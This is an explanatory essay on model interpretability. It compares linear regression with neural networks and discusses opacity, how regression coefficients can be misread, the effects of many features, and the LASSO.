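# Why high dimensionality and nonlinearity make machine learning models harder to read than linear regression

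## What is being compared, and what does it mean to read a model?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to data, usually so that people can predict one quantity from several others. Linear regression is the simplest such function in wide use, and the usual way to fit it, the method of least squares, dates from 1805. With a single input, it is a straight line. A scientist can draw the line or write down its equation, and from either one can see whether the predicted quantity rises or falls with the input, and how steeply. Deep neural networks are also functions fitted to data, and on complicated problems they often predict much better than a regression does, but nobody can look at one and see what associations it has captured. The usual explanation is that these networks take a great many inputs and combine them nonlinearly.

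### Fitting a function to data

Supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, starts from a table of past cases, with the inputs and outcome recorded for each. Each input is a *feature*, and the outcome is the *target*. In an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), the cases are patients in critical care, the features include age and pre-existing conditions, and the target is an outcome such as death. If there are n features, each case is a point in an n-dimensional *feature space*, which has one axis for each feature. The number n is the *dimensionality* of the model.

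The modeller then chooses a family of functions from features to predictions, for instance all straight lines. Members of the family differ only in the values of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A loss function scores each prediction, usually by the squared error (y − ŷ)² when the target is numerical, where y is the recorded outcome and ŷ the prediction. Fitting, or training, means searching for parameter values that make the average loss over the recorded cases small. For linear regression with squared error, a formula gives the best values directly. Neural networks have no such formula, so the computer starts from more or less arbitrary values and improves them by gradient descent. It calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

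A low loss on the recorded cases is little evidence that a function will predict new ones well, because a flexible enough function can fit every recorded case and still do badly on the next. Researchers therefore hold some cases back and measure the error on those. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, describe the intuition that a function with many parameters is prone to this failure, which statisticians call overfitting, and the finding that some networks with far more parameters than the data require still predict new cases well. This finding is partly why scientists have such large models to read.

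People use "model" loosely for everything involved in machine learning. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) distinguish the training sample (the data), the training engine (the program that adjusts the parameters) and the *learned model* (the fitted function that training produces). A scientist hopes to read the learned model.

### A regression and a network for the same students

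Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through both kinds of model on one dataset, which covers students at two Portuguese public schools in 2005 and 2006. It holds grades on a scale from 0 to 20 along with some thirty other attributes, among them age, parents' education, absences and weekend drinking. Their imaginary researcher first predicts the mathematics grade from one feature, the grade in Portuguese, and gets

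ŷ = 10.46 + 0.77x

Here x is a student's Portuguese grade minus the average, 12.55. A student with 14.55 in Portuguese has x = 2, and the model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 + 0.77 × 2 = 12.0. The number 0.77 is a *coefficient*, a parameter that multiplies one feature. The intercept, 10.46, is the prediction for a student whose Portuguese grade is average.

She then fits a three-layer neural network to all the available features. The table shows the network's formula beside that of a linear regression with n features.

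| | Linear regression | Three-layer neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | ŷ = b + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ | ŷ = σ₃(W₃σ₂(W₂σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃) |
| Input | x₁ to xₙ, the features | x, the same features written as one column of numbers |
| Parameters | the coefficients a₁ to aₙ and the intercept b | every entry of the weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and of the bias vectors b₁, b₂, b₃ |
| Chosen before fitting | which features enter the sum | the activation functions σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and the number of units in each layer |
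| Intermediate quantities | none | the hidden units, which are the outputs of σ₁ and σ₂ |
| Output | the prediction ŷ | the prediction ŷ |

The network's formula is evaluated from the inside out. The matrix W₁ has a row for each unit in the first layer and a column for each feature, so each row holds one unit's weights. The unit multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and its bias, and passes the sum through the activation function σ₁. The researcher in the example uses *ReLU*, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, inputs of 4 and 2 give a sum of 1 and a value of 1, while inputs of 4 and 5 give a sum of −2 and a value of 0. The second layer does the same with the first layer's values, and the third turns the second layer's values into a prediction. The units in the first two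 layers are *hidden units*, whose values are calculated as intermediate steps rather than measured.

On students the researcher had kept out of the training data, the mean squared error falls from 16.0 for the line to 8.9 for the network, so a typical error shrinks from about 4 grade points to about 3. The improvement could come from the network's many additional features, its nonlinear form, or both. Separating the two contributions would require a linear regression on all the features.

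### Two counts and two kinds of linearity

Dimensionality, the number of input features, is easy to confuse with size, the number of parameters. Suppose a network takes 32 numerical features and has two hidden layers of 64 units each. The first hidden layer has 64 × 32 weights and 64 biases, the second has 64 × 64 weights and 64 biases, and the output has 64 weights and one bias, for a total of 6,337 parameters. A linear regression on the same features has 33. Doubling the width of both hidden layers raises the network's count to 20,865 but leaves its dimensionality at 32. A polynomial of degree nine in one feature has ten parameters and a dimensionality of one.

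The word "linear" is ambiguous too. Polynomial regression with one feature fits a curve such as ŷ = b + a₁x + a₂x². Increasing x by 1 changes the prediction by a₁ + a₂(2x + 1), which depends on the starting value of x, so the function is nonlinear in the feature. Relabeling x² as a second feature would make the prediction a weighted sum of features, but the scientist has still measured only x. The function is linear in the parameters, however, because each parameter only multiplies a known quantity (1, x or x²). The method that fits a straight line therefore also fits this curve, and statisticians count polynomial regression as linear regression. Duarte and colleagues define linear regression as linear in the parameters, "not in x!". Authors who blame nonlinearity for making models hard to read mean nonlinearity in the features, and a ReLU network is nonlinear in both its features and its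 parameters.

### The claim about graphs and weighted sums

Termine and colleagues argue that a learned model is the same kind of thing as the statistical models scientists have long used. Both are curves, or sometimes probability distributions, in a feature space. The "only relevant differences" they see are that machine learning models are high-dimensional and nonlinear, and each difference removes a familiar way of reading a model. Scientists can draw a model with one or two features as a line or a plane, but they can't draw one with hundreds of features. They can also read a linear model as a weighted sum, with a visible weight for each feature, but a function that passes the features through several nonlinear transformations can't be written that way.

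Their example is a regression of cancer risk on age. The plotted line slopes upwards, so a reader can see at a glance that the model associates greater age with greater risk. In the equation Y = rX + b, where X is age and Y is cancer risk, they take r as the strength of the correlation (strictly, it is a slope, whose size depends on the units). Beside the line they print a far more complicated picture of a deep network, from which no reader could extract a comparable statement.

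The picture is weak evidence for the claim. It comes from a gallery of loss landscapes, which plot a network's error against its parameters, whereas the regression line plots a prediction against a feature. A fair comparison would plot the network's predicted risk against age. If age were the only feature, that graph would be a curve in a plane, as easy to draw as the line. So the argument has to rest on the number of features and on the formula.

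The network in the table has an explicit formula, and after training every number in it is known, but it has no formula in which each feature appears once with one number attached. A model can also have one of the two formats without the other. A linear regression on five hundred features is a weighted sum but can't be graphed, while a wavy curve in one feature can be graphed but isn't a weighted sum. Other models can be read in other formats. A small decision tree, for example, is a handful of nested if-then questions, which most people can follow without a graph or sum. Termine and colleagues count decision trees as machine learning models, though they exclude linear regression and concede that the boundary is not clear.

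### Which kind of opacity

Philosophers call these difficulties opacity, a term that covers several different problems. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguishes opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the characteristics and scale of the algorithms themselves. Secrecy and technical illiteracy don't apply when a trained scientist can see all of a model's parameters. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, add that neither is unique to machine learning, since people also make decisions on secret or technical grounds without it. They reserve "inscrutability" for rules so numerous, complex and interdependent that people can't practically inspect them.

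By their test, a person understands a model, in a minimal sense, if that person can work out mentally how it turns inputs into outputs, either for every input or at least for changes in some of the features. This is easy for the one-feature regression of mathematics grades. The illustrative network with 6,337 parameters needs more than six thousand multiplications for a single student, which is too many for anyone to do mentally, though a patient person could do them on paper. A person can pass the test without any idea of why an association holds. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast, a rule that would be easy to read but still baffling.

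The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity is thus always relative to a person. Even in a mathematical proof, Humphreys notes, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, but philosophers now apply the term to deep networks as readily as to climate models, as in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026).

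Two later refinements make the definition easier to apply to a learned model. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), define "knowing" as having access to the steps of a justification and being able to survey them. A neural network usually meets only the first condition, since anyone with the file has access to every weight but no one can survey them all. Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), counts an element as relevant if a person can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. Whether a model is opaque depends on which elements count as relevant. If every multiplication counts, a regression with a very long list of features is opaque too, but if only the broad relation between age and risk counts, a good summary might remove the opacity of a very large network. Humphreys later described the opacity of deep networks as "representational opacity",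 and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) connects this with quantities inside a network that have no clear meaning for scientists in the field.

In a learned model, the calculation from features to prediction might be opaque, and so might the training that set the parameters. Anders Søgaard calls a model *inference-opaque* if experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives the outputs it gives, and *training-opaque* if they cannot say, on inspection, how in general its parameters came from the training data. The claim about graphs and weighted sums concerns inference-opacity, because it is about the finished function. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, trace the opacity of the learning process to feedback in gradient-based optimisation and to the process's sensitivity to the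 initial weights and the training data. They suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible.

The phrase "in general" in the definition of inference-opacity means that explaining why the network predicted a 9 for one student would not make the network transparent. The phrase "on inspection" means that a model can be inference-opaque and still become understandable through further analysis with plots, scores or experiments. Søgaard argues that size is enough to make a model inference-opaque and that nonlinearity alone is not. If this is correct, the two properties that Termine and colleagues name contribute very unequally to opacity.

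## What can a scientist read off a linear regression, and when does the reading mislead?

People who call neural networks opaque usually have linear regression in mind as the transparent alternative. How transparent it is depends on what a scientist wants to understand. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) distinguishes understanding *of* a model, which means grasping the fitted function, from understanding *with* a model, which means using it to learn about whatever produced the data. A small linear regression gives a scientist nearly all the understanding of the model they could want, but learning about the source of the data depends on assumptions that do not appear in the equation.

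### Four properties of the fitted function

Räz lists four properties that make linear models easy to grasp. One is a simple geometric shape. With more than two features, the line or plane becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface of higher dimension that nobody can draw. Räz still finds it implausible that a linear model becomes wholly uninterpretable at that point.

Each coefficient also has a direct meaning, as the weight of one feature in the prediction. Linear models are additive too, meaning that the prediction is a sum of contributions that each depend on only one feature. Finally, the same change in a feature produces the same change in the prediction, whatever the features' starting values. This condition is stronger than additivity, and only linear models meet it. For example, the function ŷ = x₁² + x₂ is additive, but raising x₁ by 1 adds 1 to the prediction if x₁ starts at 0 and 7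 if it starts at 3.

Because of this constant response, knowing how a linear model behaves at one point is enough to know how it behaves everywhere. A scientist who can't see the coefficients of a model with n features can work them out, along with the intercept, by requesting n + 1 predictions. The first request sets every feature to zero and returns the intercept. Each of the others raises a single feature to 1 and leaves the rest at zero. For the model of mathematics grades, the predictions 10.46 and 11.23 determine all the others. Räz points out that a decision tree allows no such inference, because its behaviour in one region of the feature space doesn't show how it behaves in another.

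All four properties belong to the function, and Räz deliberately sets aside whether the function fits the world. In particular, the modeller imposes the constant response by choosing a family that contains only straight lines. The fitted slope will then be the same for weak and strong students, no matter how the students differ.

### What the student grades support

Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to learn about students from the line ŷ = 10.46 + 0.77x, which predicts mathematics grades from Portuguese grades. They call such a model *elementwise representational*, meaning that each of its variables, relations and parameters stands for something in the phenomenon. The intercept stands for the average mathematics grade among students with an average Portuguese grade. It has this meaning only because she centred the feature, measuring each Portuguese grade from the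 average. If she had used the raw Portuguese grade, the intercept would be about 0.8, the predicted mathematics grade of a student who got zero in Portuguese.

The slope stands for a comparison between groups. Students who are one point apart in Portuguese are, on average, 0.77 points apart in mathematics.

Both numbers are estimates from a sample, so the researcher reports a 95% confidence interval for each: [10.05, 10.88] for the intercept and [0.63, 0.91] for the slope. If the modelling assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of samples. The interval for the slope excludes 0, so the data are hard to reconcile with no linear association. It also excludes 1, so they are hard to reconcile with mathematics grades rising point for point with Portuguese grades.

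Neither interval describes individual students. The model's typical error on new students is about 4 points, so someone with a predicted grade of 12 could easily get 8 or 16. The intercept's interval is much narrower because the intercept is a kind of average, and the mathematics file covers 395 students. The size of the errors also matters for the researcher's conclusion that language and mathematics skills are "strongly and positively related". The slope's interval supports "positively", but "strongly" needs further evidence, because the points could lie close to a line with a slope of 0.77 or scatter widely around it.

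The intervals assume, as Freiesleben and colleagues mention, that the true relationship is linear, that the errors follow a normal distribution, and that their spread is the same at every Portuguese grade. With several hundred students, normality probably matters least. The usual formula also treats the students as independent draws from the population of interest. But these students came from two schools in the Alentejo region. Classmates share teachers, so their grades may not be independent, and no calculation on those grades can show how different a third school would be.

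### The meaning of a coefficient depends on the other features

In a regression with several features, a coefficient is the change in the expected outcome when one feature increases by one unit and the others in the equation stay fixed. *On identification in ill-posed linear regression* (2025) writes this as βᵢ = ∂E(y|x)/∂xᵢ and restricts it to correctly specified models whose features are not highly correlated. Adding or dropping a feature changes what stays fixed, and so changes what every other coefficient measures.

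A coefficient's sign can change too. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives the example of flu and vaccination, whose association may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a population is old, and that 80% of the old and 20% of the young are vaccinated. Among the old, 12% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the rates are 2% and 4%. Overall, 10% of vaccinated people catch flu, against 7.2% of the unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A regression of flu on vaccination alone therefore has a coefficient of +0.028. Adding an indicator for old age changes the coefficient on vaccination to −0.05. The first coefficient correctly describes the difference across the whole population, and the second the average difference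 within age groups, but a reader who sees only the first equation cannot tell that age is missing.

Strong correlation between features causes a different problem. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, then x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ are the same predictor, and no amount of data can distinguish between their coefficients. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the more common case in which features are nearly duplicates. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, the correlation matrix has eigenvalue 1 + ρ in the direction where both weights rise together and 1 − ρ in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The sampling variance of the weights in each direction is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. At ρ = 0.99, the variance is 199 times as large in the second direction, so the data determine the sum of the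 weights about 14 times as precisely as their difference. One sample might yield weights of 3 and −2, and the next −2 and 3, with almost the same predictions.

Sharma and colleagues show such instability in physics data, including a dataset of superconducting materials in which many features are similar summaries of the same elemental property. They set two conditions for interpreting weights physically: the weights should be reproducible across datasets from the same source, and physically similar features should have similar weights. Large weights of alternating sign violate the second condition, and they can appear even in a model that predicts new cases well. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights, reduces the alternation. But the analyst has to choose the strength of the penalty, and Sharma and colleagues found that changing it can alter the pattern of weights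 with almost no change in predictive performance.

### A large weight on an uninformative feature

A coefficient can mislead even when it is stable. Let s and n be independent quantities, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A scientist wants to predict y = s but can measure only x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n. The table shows the best linear model for each choice of features.

| Features in the model | Best linear model | Mean squared error |
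|---|---|---|
| x₂ only | ŷ = 0 | 1 |
| x₁ only | ŷ = 0.5x₁ | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | ŷ = x₁ − x₂ | 0 |

The feature x₂ is independent of y, so it cannot predict y on its own. But it has a weight of −1 in the joint model, as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁, because subtracting x₂ removes the noise from x₁. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. The term predates 1974, when Conger proposed a revised definition.

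Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) alerted brain researchers to the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Brain researchers often train linear classifiers on recordings from many channels and then read the weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. In the paper's version of the example, one channel records a brain signal mixed with a distractor such as the heartbeat, and another records only the distractor.

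Haufe and colleagues' second example is even more misleading for someone who reads the weights as a map. The average of x₁ differs between two experimental conditions (1.5 in one, −1.5 in the other) and the average of x₂ does not, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone. Both weights are positive this time, so a negative sign is not a reliable way to identify a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

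*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a hypothetical disease that depends on blood pressure and is unrelated to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, however, so a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who looks at the coefficients could then wrongly conclude that age itself predicts the disease.

The weight of −1 correctly describes how y varies with x₂ when x₁ is held fixed, since among cases with the same x₁, those with a higher x₂ have a lower y. A scientist would misread the weight by taking it for an association between x₂ and y on their own. How damaging suppressors are therefore depends on what a scientist means by an important feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines importance as statistical dependence between the feature and the target, and by that definition x₂ has none.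 An engineer deciding which sensors to keep would still consider x₂ important, because removing it raises the error from 0 to 0.5.

Haufe and colleagues recover the association by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. This gives, up to scale, the covariance of each feature with the model's output. The covariance matrix has to come from the data, because the weights don't contain that information. In the example, the variances of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1 and their covariance is 1, so the result is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 for x₁ and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 for x₂, as it should be. Researchers still use this transformation. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity. For an ordinary least-squares fit, however, the result is the same as the covariance of each feature with the target,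 which anyone could calculate without fitting a joint model.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) acknowledges that a suppressor in real data may also carry a little of the signal, and that the correct importance score is then unclear, except that it shouldn't be zero.

### When the true relationship is not a line

So far the true relationship has been linear or nearly so, but scientists also fit lines to relationships that curve. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) explain in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that least squares then estimates the best linear approximation to the true relationship. That approximation is well defined, but its slope depends on which values of the feature occur.

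Take y = x², with no noise. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. Between 1 and 2 the slope is 3, and between −1 and 1 it is 0, even though x completely determines y. Three laboratories could study the same law over these ranges and correctly report three different coefficients. More data would not bring their results together. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) notes that a larger sample makes the estimate of the best approximation more accurate but does not shrink the gap between that approximation and the truth.

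Curvature also makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable. If the true relationship is curved, two random samples of x values give different best-fitting lines, even with no noise in y, and the textbook formula ignores this variation. Buja and colleagues compare it with two alternatives that remain valid in large samples. One is the "sandwich" formula, which estimates uncertainty from the individual squared errors. The other is a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole cases from the data with replacement, refits the line each time, and records how much the coefficients vary.

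They tried all three methods on 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, in a regression from a study of homelessness. The coefficient on the percentage of industrial property was 0.905. Its textbook standard error was 0.321, which puts the estimate 2.8 standard errors from zero and makes it significant by the usual convention. Its bootstrap standard error was 0.577, which puts it only 1.6 standard errors from zero. For median income the correction lowered the standard error, from 0.187 to 0.114, so a reader can't tell the direction of the correction from the equation. The coefficient on vacant property was more than 3 standard errors from zero under every method.

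*Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) starts from a 1996 theorem by Yitzhaki about regressions with one feature. When the true relationship is a curve, the fitted slope is a weighted average of the curve's slopes, with the greatest weight at the feature's mean and none at the ends of its range. For y = x² between 0 and 1, the slope at a point t is 2t and its weight is 6t(1 − t), so the average is 1, as above. If mathematics grades don't rise in a straight line with Portuguese grades, 0.77 therefore has a weaker but still useful interpretation than the original one, as an estimate of average steepness that gives the most weight to students near the middle.

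Kunievsky shows that a similar reading holds with more features if the average value of the feature of interest is a linear function of the others. The coefficient then gives more weight to groups in which the feature varies more. In the flu example, the coefficient of −0.05 is the average of −0.08 for the old and −0.02 for the young, weighted equally because vaccination varies equally in the two groups. If the features are nonlinearly related, the coefficient can be biased. Suppose z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, y = z², and x is z² plus independent noise with the same variance as z². Once z is known, x adds nothing to the prediction of y. But a linear regression of y on x and z gives x a coefficient of 0.5 and z a coefficient of 0. A linear term in z cannot capture z², so the regression uses x as a proxy for it.

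### From association to cause

The most important misreading in practice is probably to treat a slope as a causal effect. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine that their researcher also wants to know whether tutoring in Portuguese improves mathematics grades. She can't learn this from the slope of 0.77, because it comes from comparing different students, and those with better Portuguese grades may also study more or have more help at home. If those differences account for the whole association, tutoring in Portuguese would not change mathematics grades.

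Lipton cites a model of pneumonia deaths that assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withheld from asthma patients the treatment that kept their death rate low.

Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"*, observe that researchers in many fields have long interpreted regression coefficients as causal effects without asking whether this was justified. Their simplest counterexample is a feature that is an effect of the target. If Y causes X, a regression of Y on X will still usually have a nonzero slope, though changing X would not change Y. In the suppressor example, too, the coefficient on x₂ is not a causal effect. Raising n would raise x₁ and x₂ equally and leave both y and the prediction unchanged.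 Raising the recorded value of x₂ alone by 1 would lower the prediction by 1 without changing y. The weight of −1 correctly describes how the prediction responds to the model's inputs, but a scientist can't use it to work out how to change y.

A coefficient can sometimes be read as a causal effect. The coefficient on vaccination would be an average effect of vaccination on flu if, among people of the same age group, nothing else that affects flu differed between the vaccinated and the unvaccinated. But that is an assumption about how people come to get vaccinated, and a scientist has to defend it with evidence from outside the regression. Bonvini and colleagues add that users can mistakenly read causes into the importance scores of a complicated model just as easily as into coefficients.

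### How high a standard linear regression sets

Salih and Wang (2024) conclude in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* that linear regression is not easy to interpret and that simple models should be treated the same way as complex ones when explaining them. They are right if the aim is to learn about the world, because correlated features, suppressors and confounding come from the data and would also affect a neural network trained on it. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about nonlinear models in general.

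A linear regression is still easier to interpret than a neural network. If it has only a few features, a scientist can state exactly how it will respond to any input, including inputs nobody has tried. A scientist can't do the same by looking at a network's weights, and a single weight deep inside the network has no textbook interpretation. When the textbook interpretation of a regression coefficient fails, a scientist who knows the data can still work out what the coefficient means, because the covariance correction, the weighted average of slopes and the bias from nonlinearly related features all follow from the least-squares formula.

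A fair comparison therefore assumes that linear regression gives the scientist full knowledge of the fitted function, but evidence about the world that is only as good as their knowledge of the data. Even knowledge of the function comes in degrees. Räz accepts Lipton's point that people may lose their overall grasp of a linear model as the number of features grows, even though the model is still a sum with one coefficient per feature.

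## What is lost when a model has many features?

Termine and colleagues argue that high dimensionality makes a model impossible to graph. More features also make a model harder to keep in mind as a whole, and the data may no longer determine its coefficients. For a scientist, this last problem is probably the most serious, because it can affect even an equation short enough to read in a minute.

### Seeing a function in slices

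Graphing a function of d features takes d + 1 axes, one for each feature and one for the prediction. With three or more features, a scientist can only look at slices or projections of the function. A slice plots the prediction against one or two features while holding the others at chosen values. A projection collapses the other features instead, for example by averaging over them, as a partial dependence plot does.

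Slices are enough to show a linear regression, because its response to each feature is the same everywhere. With 32 features, about the number in the student data, fixing the other 31 at different values moves a slice up or down but doesn't tilt it, so 32 small plots show the whole function. A list of the coefficients and the intercept contains the same information, so the scientist loses very little without the full graph. Slices also work for curved additive models, because each feature has a single curve whose shape doesn't depend on the other features.

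Slices fail when features interact, because the shape of each slice depends on where the other features are fixed. If ŷ = x₁x₂, the slice along x₁ rises when x₂ is 1, falls when x₂ is −1 and is flat when x₂ is 0. Plotting the features two at a time would show this interaction, and a person could look through the 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of 32 features in a day. But each plot still fixes the other 30 features. If ŷ = x₁x₂x₃ and the scientist fixes every feature outside the plot at 0, all 496 surfaces are flat, because every pair leaves out at least one of the three features that matter. The scientist would wrongly conclude that the output doesn't depend on any of the features. Trying just one low and one high value for each of the other 30 features would take 2³⁰ plots, or about a billion, for every pair.

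Even a computer can't check a model's predictions for every combination of feature values. With 32 features, a table of predictions for ten values of each feature would have 10³² cells. At a billion predictions per second, filling it would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ years. Anyone who examines the model point by point therefore has to choose which points to check.

### The picture of the deep network

The picture that Termine and colleagues print beside their regression line doesn't illustrate any of this, because it shows a loss landscape and not, as their caption says, a model that a deep network learned. Javier Ideami, who runs the gallery it comes from, builds such pictures from hundreds of thousands of loss values sampled "across weight space".

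*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers make such plots. They start from the fitted parameters θ*, choose two random directions δ and η in parameter space, and plot the loss L(θ* + αδ + βη) against α and β. Each point on the surface represents a model with different parameter values, and the point's height is that model's average error on the training data. The learned model is a single point in the centre of the plot.

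A rugged loss surface therefore doesn't show that the learned function is complicated. Li and colleagues compared two 56-layer classifiers of the same images, one with skip connections (links that carry values past some of the layers) and one without. The network with skip connections had a much smoother surface and a test error of 5.89%, compared with 13.31% for the other, but its associations between inputs and predictions were no easier to read. A plot of the surface can also change when the function stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every prediction the same, but it can make a naive plot look flatter or sharper. Li and colleagues remove this effect by rescaling the random directions along which they plot the surface.

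For a network with many features, the fair comparison to the regression line would be a plot of its predictions as one feature varies, with the fixed values of the other features listed beside it. That plot might look as simple as the line.

### Keeping the whole model in mind

A scientist who can't graph a model can still try to work through its formula. Lipton discusses a strict sense of transparency, *simulatability*, which requires that a person can do every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human capacities are so limited that the ambiguity covers only a few orders of magnitude. He also distinguishes a model's size from the computation needed for one prediction. For instance, a decision tree with 4,096 leaves may need only 12 questions to classify a case.

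In linear regression, every feature with a nonzero coefficient enters every prediction. A regression that treats each pixel of a 100 by 100 pixel photograph as a feature has 10,001 parameters. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 14 hours to work out one prediction by hand. A neural network with 32 features and a single hidden layer of two units has 69 parameters, and the same person could work out its prediction in about six minutes. Lipton says that sufficiently high-dimensional linear models could be less transparent than compact neural networks.

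Another of Lipton's criteria is *decomposability*, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A linear model can meet this criterion with any number of features, as long as the features mean something to people. Lipton points out that anonymous or heavily engineered features fail the test. In the regression on photographs, the coefficient on the pixel in row 37 and column 52 is exactly the change in the prediction when that pixel gets one unit brighter, but hardly any scientist would want to know that number. The problem here is the kind of feature more than the number of features. A regression on 10,000 well-defined medical measurements would be decomposable, though no one could simulate it.

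Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, uses this difference to distinguish two grades of access. A model is *fathomable* if a person can inspect it all at once, which he takes to require both linearity and low dimensionality. A large linear model is only *intelligible*, meaning a person can inspect it, but not all at once. Zerilli attributes its obscurity to practical limits on human attention and working memory. He thinks deep networks are opaque in a different way, because people can't disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs. He calls these networks only *tractable*, meaning a computer can carry out all their operations, which is true of every technical system. Søgaard disagrees that large linear models are a special case, because he thinks size is enough to make a model inference-opaque.

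Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity, which fits poorly with his classifying random forests as intelligible, since they are not linear. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, often hundreds. A person can inspect any one of the trees, but if age appears in most of them, no single tree shows how the forest's prediction depends on age. Inspecting a linear model in pieces is much more useful, because each coefficient fully describes how the prediction responds to one feature.

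Even with a linear model, understanding each feature's effect may not be enough to understand the model as a whole. Suppose each of 10,000 features raises or lowers the prediction by 0.01, with signs that vary haphazardly from case to case. Most of the contributions cancel, and a typical prediction ends up about 1 away from the intercept. Any ten features together account for at most 0.1 of this, so no short list of features explains why one case has a high prediction. A scientist can still say exactly how the prediction would change if any one feature were a unit higher. Räz thinks understanding declines in this way for every type of model, not just linear ones, as the number of inputs grows.

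### Too few cases for the space

Extra features also weaken the evidence for the fitted function. If a researcher divides each of 32 features into two ranges, low and high, the feature space has 2³² cells, or about 4.3 billion. The 395 students in the mathematics file can occupy at most about one cell in 11 million. Even a survey of everyone alive would average about two people per cell.

Similar cases also become hard to find. Suppose the features are independent and each varies evenly over its range. With one feature, an interval covering 10% of the range contains about a tenth of the students. With 32 features, a box that contains a tenth of them has to cover 93% of the range of every feature (0.93³² is about 0.1), so the students in it have very little in common.

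Real data are less scattered than this, because features tend to be correlated. A student whose mother has a degree is more likely to have a father with one, and some combinations of features never occur. A model can predict well if it is accurate where cases occur. But most of the feature space is far from any recorded case, and there the predictions depend on the family of functions the modeller chose. A linear regression extends its hyperplane across the gaps, while a neural network may predict something quite different, and the recorded cases can't show which is right. A scientist who plots a slice through an empty region mostly sees the effects of the modeller's choice.

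### Different coefficients with the same fit

Duplicated features leave a model's coefficients undetermined. A similar problem arises without duplicates when a model has more features than cases. Suppose a scientist records two cases with three features each, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the outcome is 1 in both. The table shows three linear models without an intercept.

| Model | Prediction for (1, 0, 1) | Prediction for (0, 1, 1) | Prediction for a new case, (1, 1, 0) |
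|---|---|---|---|
| ŷ = x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ŷ = x₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ŷ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ | 1 | 1 | 4 |

All three models fit the recorded cases perfectly, with a weight of 0, 1 or −1 on x₃. Tibshirani (2012) explains in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* that whenever there are more features than observations, at least one feature has a positive coefficient in one least-squares solution and a negative coefficient in another, which generally makes the coefficients impossible to interpret. Changing how weight is divided between duplicated features doesn't change the predictions as long as the features remain equal, but these three models make different predictions for the new case, as the last column shows. The data therefore determine neither the function nor its coefficients.

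Allowing for interactions can give a model more terms than there are students, even if nothing new is measured. Adding the product of every pair of the 32 student features gives 32 + 496 = 528 terms.

### How the LASSO chooses features

The usual remedy is to look for a model in which most coefficients are zero. Statisticians call such a model *sparse*, though this has nothing to do with the sparseness of the data. The best-known method is the LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which minimises

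½ Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ|aⱼ|

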